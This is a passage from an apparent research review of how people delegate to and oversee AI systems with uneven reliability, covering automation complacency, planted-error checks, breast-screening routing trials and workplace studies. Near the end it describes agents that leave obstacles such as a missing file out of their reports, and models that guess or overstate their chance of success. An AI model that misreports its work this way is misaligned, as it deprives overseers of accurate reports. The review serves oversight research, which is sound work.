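*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) shows that a simple classifier can predict from a model's internal activity, before it produces any answer, whether it will succeed. This method doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself. Software that used these predictions, rather than a person's judgment, to route mathematics and programming questions matched the accuracy of a more expensive system at 70% lower cost.

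It is less clear how much such estimates help people, because neither Kaddour and colleagues nor Barkan and colleagues gave them to users who had to decide what to delegate. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment relied on the AI mainly according to how accurate they believed it to be, which suggests that credible estimates would change what people delegate. But the change could be for the worse, because 62% of the estimates across Kaddour and colleagues' models and methods were 70% or higher on tasks the models failed. A user who trusted these estimates would have delegated many tasks that she could have done better herself.

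### Experts who see the AI's answer

Even without knowing an AI's record, experts may be able to judge its answer by comparing it with their own information. But Dreyfuss and Raux report that in a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight.

The right weight to give the AI can be hard to work out even for someone who knows how accurate it is. Suppose a doctor gives a disease a 50% chance before she looks at the scan and an 80% chance after reading it. The AI's reading alone would also raise the chance from 50% to 80%. If the two readings are independent given the patient's true condition, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. If both readings rest entirely on the same shadow, the AI adds nothing and the chance stays at 80%. To combine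 the readings correctly, she needs to know how far the AI's evidence overlaps with her own, and this may vary from patient to patient.

Experiments with other tasks have been similarly disappointing. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises the results of a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 106 experimental studies. The benchmark in each study was the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. The effects are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

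| Group of studies | Human and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Humans better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision-making tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The meta-analysis groups studies by whether the human or the AI was better on average, not by how much the AI's performance varied between tasks. The loss in the third row can come from a uniform AI, or from an uneven one when people misjudge which tasks it does well. The row therefore doesn't show that a principal should leave the work to any AI that is better than she is.

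Suppose the owner takes back half of her tasks at random. Accuracy falls from 80% to 77.5% with the first assistant and from 78% to 76.5% with the second. Both would count as losses in which the delegate was better alone, but she should stop taking work back from the first assistant and learn which tasks to take back from the second.

### Comparing measured and required sorting

Dreyfuss and Raux's adoption experiment comes closest to measuring the share of tasks that people sort correctly. A participant who gave the AI every task sorted half of them correctly, and one who chose the best division sorted all of them correctly. Based on the reported shares, participants sorted 72% to 78% of tasks correctly with Morgan and 80% to 87% with the black box, both above the owner's 67.5%.

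But the required share depends on the payoffs. If participants in that experiment had made equally many mistakes on both types of problem, they would have needed to sort more than 78% correctly to do better than giving every problem to the AI. Their sorting task was also unusually easy, because coloured borders marked each problem's type, an aid the owner doesn't have.

Bansal and colleagues' results range from nearly perfect choices when errors followed a clean rule to about 50% when they did not. These results come from choices about single objects, with a fallback that was always right and an 80% threshold for accepting advice. Kelly, Vafa, Biswas and their colleagues mainly measured beliefs about accuracy. People with quite inaccurate beliefs can still sort tasks well, and a slight error can be enough to make them sort badly.

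The AUROC figures for AI systems are on a different scale from the owner's 67.5%, so they are not as low as they look beside it. AUROC measures how well predictions separate successes from failures, and even a delegate's best kind of task sometimes goes wrong. If the owner could identify the second assistant's strong and weak tasks perfectly, her AUROC would be only 0.79, because he gets 58% of the weak ones right. If she sorted 67.5% of the tasks correctly, it would be 0.60. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly above 0.60 before starting work, though the confidence intervals for both extend down to about 0.5.

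Even a higher AUROC would not by itself justify delegation, because it measures only how well the estimates rank tasks. A principal also needs to know whether the delegate would succeed on the highest-ranked tasks more often than her fallback would. The second assistant succeeds on 78% of tasks overall, whereas those two models succeeded on 35% and 27%. If a model fails at most tasks, a good ranking may still identify few that she should hand over.

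## Experiments: does changing reliability keep an overseer attentive?

An overseer who can't tell which tasks a delegate does badly can still catch its mistakes by checking all of its work, if she keeps paying attention. A delegate that fails noticeably from time to time may keep her more alert than one that is almost always right. If so, variable performance could help her even though she can't sort the tasks. Most experiments on this question vary reliability between good and bad spells on a single task, so they apply only indirectly to a delegate that is good at letters and bad at invoices.

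### Three tasks in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main condition, people steered by hand, managed the fuel, and monitored an automated system that dealt with faults, all at the same time. When the automation missed a fault, they were supposed to notice and step in. The share of faults the automation caught stayed at 52% for some people and at 88% for others, and for the rest it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

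People using automation whose reliability changed detected 82% of its failures, while those using automation with constant reliability detected 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues called the poorer monitoring "automation-induced complacency". When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

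The changing system caught 70% of faults on average, the midpoint of the two constant rates, so the comparison comes close to holding average reliability fixed and changing only its pattern over time.

A fault does harm only if both the machine and the person miss it. If the machine catches a share *R* of faults and the person catches a share *D* of the faults the machine misses, both miss a share (1 − *R*)(1 − *D*) of all faults.

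| Automation | Faults the machine missed | Machine failures the person missed | Faults missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating between 52% and 88% | 30% | 18% | 5% |
| Constant 88% | 12% | 67% | 8% |
| Constant 70% | 30% | 67% | 20% |

These figures are only an illustration, because the 33% detection rate pools the two constant conditions and Parasuraman and colleagues did not run a constant 70% condition. The advantage over the constant 88% system is also fragile, since it would disappear if people using that system actually detected more than 55% of its failures.

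*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the same multiplication to argue that even a weak AI can make a human safer. If a human catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 60%, both miss only 8%. But this assumes the human stays as alert with the AI as without it. Someone who detected 82% of the failures of a system with a constant reliability of 88% would leave only 2% of faults uncaught, compared with 8% at the pooled detection rate of 33%.

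An average detection rate can also hide when people pay attention. In the changing condition, 48 of every 60 machine failures fall in the bad spells. A person who caught all of those and none of the others would score 80%. Concentrating on the bad spells is useful, but she would not be alert throughout.

### Repeating the experiment

*Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (Singh, Singh and Saha, 2007) used 80 non-pilots to compare a system that always caught 87.5% of faults with one that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. People detected 59% of failures with the changing system and 41% with the constant one. Extending training with the automation from 30 to 60 minutes did not significantly change detection.

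The effect was in the same direction as in 1993, but too small to make up for the machine's extra failures. Person and machine together missed 11.5% of faults with the changing system and 7.4% with the constant one. People with the changing system also raised more false alarms.

In both experiments, people had to detect about 73% or 74% of failures for the changing system to beat the constant high-reliability one. They detected 82% in 1993 and 59% in 2007. The 2007 figure may be lower because Singh and colleagues told participants to pay attention only to the steering and fuel tasks, although they also asked them to correct any faults the automation missed. Detection rates also varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points in each group.

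Later experiments tested whether the original result depended on the set-up. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the fault display to the centre of the screen, in case people had not been looking at the edge. They reported that this did not improve monitoring. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson again found poor monitoring with automation whose reliability was constant and high.

Molloy and Parasuraman examined a more extreme case in 1996, when they made the automation fail only once in a session. People with several tasks to do often missed the failure, especially when it came late in the session. This case is closer to a very reliable modern system, where deliberately varying reliability can cause more missed faults than it prevents. Suppose a machine catches 99% of faults and its overseer detects a third of the rest, so together they miss 0.67% of faults. If the machine alternated between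 99% and 90%, the overseer would have to detect about 88% of its failures to do equally well, which is more than the 82% detected in the 1993 experiment.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Lower reliability can help even when it is constant. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though they still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

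It is less clear that reliable automation makes people's minds wander. In an experiment with 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on the automation's reliability. An overseer can also miss a failure while concentrating hard on another task.

### Is it complacent to check less?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacent", writing that to use it "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). An overseer with several tasks can't watch everything, so she should look less often at a machine that rarely fails. She will then miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly.

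For example, suppose that a pilot loses 1 point on her other tasks by looking at the engine gauges, and 5 points if a fault is missed. When there is a fault, looking saves her an average of 2.4 points if the automation catches 52% of faults, but only 0.6 if it catches 88%, so with the better system she should attend to something else. But if the airline loses 20 points from each missed fault, looking saves the airline 2.4 points even with the better system, so the pilot may be acting rationally while the airline gets too little checking.

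To show complacency, then, researchers need a standard for how much checking is enough. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson developed one for the flight simulator. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and it implies that the best way doesn't depend on the automation's reliability. By this standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit with growing complacency.

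Defenders of the concept reply that some tasks provide a clearer standard. If an operator needs particular readings to verify a machine's diagnosis, an experimenter can count how many of them she looks at before accepting it. Bahner and colleagues did this in 2008 and found that operators who had experienced failures during training were less complacent afterwards. The method answers part of the objection because it judges people's checking against what the task required, not just by how many failures they caught. It leaves open whether complete checking is worth the time when an operator has other work.

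### One overseer and several displays

A delegate whose performance is uneven is more like automation whose reliability varies between tasks than automation whose reliability varies over time. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tested variation between tasks with 96 people, who monitored several automated displays at once that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that people spread their attention fairly evenly, although an overseer with limited time should give most of it to the least reliable display. They detected about the same share of failures at each level of reliability.

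Sorting could help substantially. Suppose each display handles the same number of events and the overseer has time to check half of all events. If she spreads her checks evenly, she can catch half of the failures. If she checks everything on the 70% display and half of the events on the 85% one, she can catch three-quarters. But an overseer does not automatically direct her attention where it is needed just because reliability is uneven.

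The type of failure mattered more than the display's reliability. People failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Misses are harder to notice because the overseer has to spot a missing alarm rather than react to one. Detection rates also fell when workload was high, as in the earlier experiments.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans argued that a better AI can weaken a human's motive to work. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, developed a related model and tested it on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter can follow the AI or work out the right answer herself, which takes effort. She makes that effort only when the AI leaves her uncertain enough. She always does so if the AI is useless and never needs to if it is perfect. Her accuracy is lower with an AI between these extremes, because she sometimes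 follows it when it is wrong.

Suppose checking an application always gives the right answer, but the recruiter would give up as much as 20 points of accuracy to avoid the work. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she checks every application and gets them all right. If it improves to 85%, she follows it without checking, and her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. As in Athey and colleagues' model, an uneven AI with the same 85% average need not cause this drop if she knows where it is weak.

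Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level, which he could check against the applicant's results in an international skills test. He randomly gave them no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and told them how accurate it was. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which followed a practice phase with feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

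| Help given to the recruiter | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate AI | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate AI | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

These figures combine Dell'Acqua's estimates of each system's effect with the average for recruiters without AI. The clearest difference is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds more on each application than those with the stronger one. They also clicked slightly more often to reveal information, but that difference was not statistically significant.

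The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions was not significant either. On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in their decisions, those with the weaker AI scored about 7.4 and those with the stronger one about 7.2, a difference close to the usual threshold for significance. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's advantage. Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker AI, but its benefit was almost the same in the first and second halves of the main phase.

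The economist Jason Collins draws a different lesson from the results. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he points out that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, whereas recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. They were attentive enough to overrule it, but often did so wrongly. The reported averages imply that they rejected about 22% of its correct recommendations and only about half of its wrong ones. These rates are rough, because the same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters rejected about 95% of its errors, which seems too good for people who were right 72% of the time on their own.

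Collins also notes that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the stronger AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the ten-point difference in accuracy. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

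Some retellings overstate the result. In a passage that Collins quotes from *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, though not significantly.

The experiment also didn't test an AI with uneven performance. It compared a better AI with one that was right about 75% of the time throughout, and nobody received an AI that alternated between good and bad spells with an average of 85%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people spend less time checking a better AI, but it doesn't show that uneven performance keeps them attentive, or that an employer should choose an uneven AI over a uniform one with the same average.

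### Tests with current AI systems

If early mistakes make people more watchful, a principal could get some of the benefit of variation by having the delegate perform badly at first. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,784 participants, who checked whether an AI had extracted the right values from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. For the first three tables, the AI's suggestions were either all correct or all contained errors.

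Neither the early suggestions nor a bonus payment meaningfully affected people's performance. The design of the review task mattered more. When people had to type the right value after flagging an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. People's prior attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics detected errors more reliably. An organisation might therefore gain more by choosing sceptical reviewers and making corrections easy than by arranging for the AI to fail at the start. But the experiment varied only first impressions, so it does not rule out a benefit from repeated changes in reliability.

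AI agents carry out many steps on their own, so their overseers have more to watch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than a person can review them. The user is trying to get her own work done while supervising, which resembles the simulator's competing tasks.

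A clearer display may not be enough to make oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. People missed small but important errors when they read a detailed list of the agent's steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

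AI reviewers can slacken too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-written briefs on companies' financial results, using a tool to look up lines in the original statements. The true error rate was 30%, but when the experimenters told the model it was 3%, the model made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. An automated overseer may not get bored, but it can still check too little if it overestimates the delegate's reliability. A delegate whose reliability changes would create the same risk if the overseer's information were out of date.

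### Planting errors

An organisation can expose an overseer to failures without making the delegate worse. It can plant known errors in the delegate's work, see whether she catches them, and correct any she misses. Airport security services do this with software that adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar "canaries" for AI agents.

Suppose, using the 1993 figures, that planted errors made people as attentive to a constant 88% system as they were to the changing one. They would detect 82% of its failures, and only about 2% of real faults would go undetected by both person and machine. Without planting, that share was 5% with the changing system and 8% with the constant one. Planting would give the principal the same attention without the extra failures, though she would still have to pay for the time people spent on planted errors.

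Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure how well people review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

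In the second study, experts caught 29% of planted errors two points away from the right rating and 55% of those four points away. An organisation that plants only large errors will therefore overestimate its reviewers. Experts who noticed an error did not always act on it. They revised their own rating 21% of the time when they saw a planted error, hardly more than the 17% when the AI was right.

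If planted errors resemble real ones, they can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the trading firm's owner plants 50 errors among her second assistant's invoices, and a reviewer catches 22 of them, or 44%. If the reviewer also finds 11 real errors, the owner can estimate that there were about 25 in total and that about 14 remain. The estimate is imprecise, since catching 22 out of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 30% to 58%. To detect a modest decline in the reviewer's attention, she would need to plant more errors or combine results over several months.

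The studies of physicians and teaching experts did not compare reviewers who expected planted errors with reviewers who did not, so they don't show whether planted errors keep reviewers of current AI systems alert. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends "variable and seeded exposure" for people who review AI-written software, and recommends that they form a judgment before they see the machine's. For cyber defence, *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes that a human periodically review cases the AI would normally handle alone. Both recommendations draw on the earlier research on complacency, but neither paper tests whether its remedy works. Bahner and colleagues found that failures in training reduced complacency, which gives some reason for optimism, but an overseer who learns to recognise the planted cases could catch all of them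 and still miss the real errors.

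## Field trials and deployed systems: sending each case to the AI or to a person

An overseer who checks everything spends most of her time on work that was already fine. Breast cancer screening is an extreme example. Only a few women in every thousand have cancer, yet in Germany and Sweden two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Screening programmes also record each radiologist's decision and who turned out to have cancer, so researchers can compare radiologists with an AI system case by case. Much of the best evidence on dividing work between people and AI therefore comes from screening.

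### Tests on past cases

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an AI system made by the German company Vara, which also funded the work. The system scores each examination from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. It classifies examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and sends the rest to a radiologist. Leibig and colleagues ran the system on old examinations and kept the radiologist's original decision when the score fell between the two thresholds.

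The results below come from 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations at two screening sites that supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations the AI clears by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
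| Both, with the main thresholds | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, with thresholds that automate more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, with thresholds that find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

When the AI decided every case, it was worse than the radiologists on both measures, but the combination with the main thresholds was better than the radiologists on both. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have a cancer that screening can find. A radiologist working alone would find 523 of these cancers, the AI alone 508 and the combination 539. The radiologist would raise about 6,600 false alarms, the AI 8,600 and the combination 5,700.

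This design comes close to isolating the effect of unevenness. The first three rows use the same AI and the same radiologists' decisions, and differ only in how the cases are divided. Giving the AI the cases it was confident about and the radiologist the rest did better than the radiologist alone, so the AI must have been better on its share. It also did better than the AI alone, so the radiologist must have been better on the remaining cases. Leibig and colleagues did not test a uniform AI, but one that was slightly worse than the radiologist on every kind of examination could not have produced this gain.

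The test treated every confident classification as accepted by the radiologists, so it did not measure how they would react to the AI. It also included only cancers that screening had detected, so it could not show whether the AI would have found tumours that both radiologists missed.

CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, is designed to work out when an AI should defer to a clinician (Google DeepMind, 2023). It learns a deferral rule from the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis in past cases, without changing the AI itself. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with an arbitrator, while missing no more cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. An organisation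 therefore can't assume that a deferral rule will help with whichever system it has bought.

In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most severe scarring of the liver, and the AI was better at detecting the early stages of scarring. Routing cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. Doctors can't route cases by stage, because the stage is what they are trying to find out, so the routing has to rely on something known beforehand, such as the AI's confidence.

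### PRAIM: routing in everyday use

Vara's system later went into routine use at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study known as PRAIM, which covered women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. It compared 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI with 201,079 for whom neither did.

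The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists using it could see the tag before they read the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software showed nothing at first. If the radiologist called such an examination normal, a warning prompted her to look again. For the remaining two-fifths or so, the software showed no prediction. Radiologists still read every examination, so the AI directed their attention but made no decisions.

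After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the AI, they spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times without the AI, so they don't report how much time it saved. They calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, radiologists would have had 57% less reading to do, and the detection rate would still have been 17% higher than without the AI.

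The individual decisions explain that result. Radiologists saw the warning 2,233 times and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In the same group, they found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Automating those examinations would have meant missing those 20 cancers, about a tenth as many as the warnings helped radiologists find.

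In PRAIM, which was not a randomised trial, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this partly because the AI software lacked a synchronised zoom for part of the study and because colleagues' annotations didn't display properly across different programs. This switching left the comparison group with more than its share of suspicious cases.

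Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the data according to who had read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. The size of the benefit depends heavily on this correction. Before reweighting, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it, while recalls were 44.5 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.4 without it. Simulations and a placebo analysis supported the method.

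Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis. PRAIM is good evidence that this way of dividing attention works, but it does not isolate the effect of the AI's uneven performance. It compared screening with AI to screening without it, and a well-timed second opinion might have helped even if the AI had been equally good at every kind of examination.

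### MASAI: a randomised trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

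The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives rates of 6.4 and 5.0 from a later analysis, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading for radiologists. Standard screening takes 200 readings for every 100 women, so a 44% reduction leaves about 112, meaning that only about one woman in eight needed a second radiologist.

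Detecting more cancers is not clearly a benefit if the extra ones were harmless. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial established that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but not that it lowered the rate.

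The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, so overdiagnosis is a less likely explanation for the gain than it was in PRAIM.

MASAI provides even less evidence than PRAIM about uneven performance, because its score measures how likely cancer is, not how likely the AI is to be wrong. The trial also gave radiologists the AI's marks while reducing second readings, and the results can't separate the effects of these changes. The trial does show that a score can direct scarce attention well. In the experiment with several automated displays, people left to themselves spread their attention almost evenly.

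### Consultants with no signal to sort by

Unlike the radiologists in these programmes, the management consultants in the best-known experiment on uneven AI had no score for each case. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026; results first released in 2023) randomly gave 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group no AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT-4 with brief training in how to prompt it.

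About half of the consultants did 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The others solved a business case about brand strategy, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed the two assignments to be about equally complex, and adjusted them in pilot tests until GPT-4 was clearly useful for the first but needed human guidance on the second.

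| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of work on the shoe tasks (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Consultants with the right answer to the brand case | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent on the brand case | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Rated coherence of the answer to the brand case | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 also completed 12% more of the shoe tasks and worked about 25% faster on them. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), GPT-4 handled the numbers in the brand case correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and consultants followed it to the wrong conclusion. A manager might not have noticed, because answers written with GPT-4 read better (last row of the table) even though they were wrong more often. Among consultants with GPT-4, those who received training did worse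 than those who didn't, though the difference could be chance.

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 helped weaker consultants most. Those who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task without AI improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half. This fits the theory, in which a delegate adds more where the fallback is poor. However, people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next anyway, which may explain part of the gap.

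The experiment shows that skilled people can fail to notice where an AI is weak, even in their own field. It can't show how often this happens at work, because the researchers used only one brand case and chose it for its difficulty. Each consultant did only one of the two assignments, so the experiment didn't test whether consultants could learn which tasks to give the AI. It compared an uneven AI with no AI, but not with a uniform one. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to which tasks current systems do badly.

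### Later studies of office work and coding

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, found a similar split within a single piece of work. In October 2024, they randomly paired each of 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The pairs had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and both partners could write text, choose pictures and generate new ones.

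People with an AI partner made 50% more ads per person than people with a human partner. A pair of people made about a third more ads than a person with an AI, so the AI only partly replaced a second worker. Independent raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. People who left more of the writing to the AI got better text but no better images. Someone who delegated the text to the AI and chose the images with another person might have gotten both the better text and the better images, but the experiment did not assign anyone to work that way.

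In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well. Ju and Aral attribute this to the AI's strengths and weaknesses cancelling out, but the evidence is thin. They estimate that the better text raised the click rate by about 1% and that the worse images had almost no measurable effect. The overall comparison could not detect a 1% difference, so a real but tiny advantage for the human-AI teams would have produced much the same results.

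The evidence on coding is less clear. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. It started a larger experiment that August, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers benefit most, the experiment understates the gain. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considers its data only weak evidence of how much.

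Using the same data, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI reduced working time by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developers made those predictions before knowing whether they would be allowed to use AI on the task. They therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, although the refusals affect this estimate too.

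Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026. Engineers who adopted coding agents completed about 24% more pull requests (packages of code changes) than they otherwise would have. They chose which work to give the agents, so the figure reflects selective use. It measures the number of changes, not their value. Most of these engineers already had other AI tools.

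People who study AI can misjudge its strengths too. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a company worked on robotics tasks with and without an agent. The agent did not help them finish more tasks or finish them faster. The researchers had expected it to do best on three tasks because a language model had handled similar ones in their earlier tests, but it did worst on those three. The researchers blame the difference between clean tests and real work, as well as the developers' inexperience with agents.

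Such results are hard to combine into a general figure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used only five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support simple claims that ignore context.

### Whether a system reveals its weak spots

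A user has less sorting to do if the AI says "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. In tests, coding models often predicted that they would succeed at tasks they then failed, so an organisation should check how reliably an AI admits what it doesn't know before depending on it to do so. It can ask the AI factual questions and measure its guessing rate. This is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the AI gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

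To see why the guessing rate matters, suppose two models each answer 60% of the trading firm owner's questions correctly, but one has a guessing rate of 60% and the other 5%. She accepts every answer she gets and answers the remaining questions herself, with her usual 75% accuracy.

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers from the model | Questions returned to the owner | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
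| 60% | 24% | 16% | 72% |
| 5% | 2% | 38% | 88.5% |

She does worse with the first model than alone. The first model would need to answer about 84% of the questions correctly to be as useful to her as the second. But the second model gives her more than twice as much work, and the questions it can't answer may also be harder for her.

The rate doesn't measure how good a model is. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and a cautious model may withhold answers that would have been right. Factual questions are also an easy case, because "I don't know" is a natural reply to them, so a low rate doesn't show whether a model would recognise that it is about to mishandle an invoice.

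Agents that carry out longer tasks can hide a weakness by leaving something out of their report. If a missing file blocks part of the work and the agent doesn't mention it, the principal has no reason to take the task back. An organisation can test for this by removing a file from a few tasks and counting how often the agent reports it missing.

### Measuring reliability by type of task

An organisation that wants to use an AI selectively first needs to know how well the AI does on each type of task, since a benchmark average can mislead. Gans points out that the organisation can also use this knowledge to decide which improvements are worth paying for and when to verify the AI's output after deployment.

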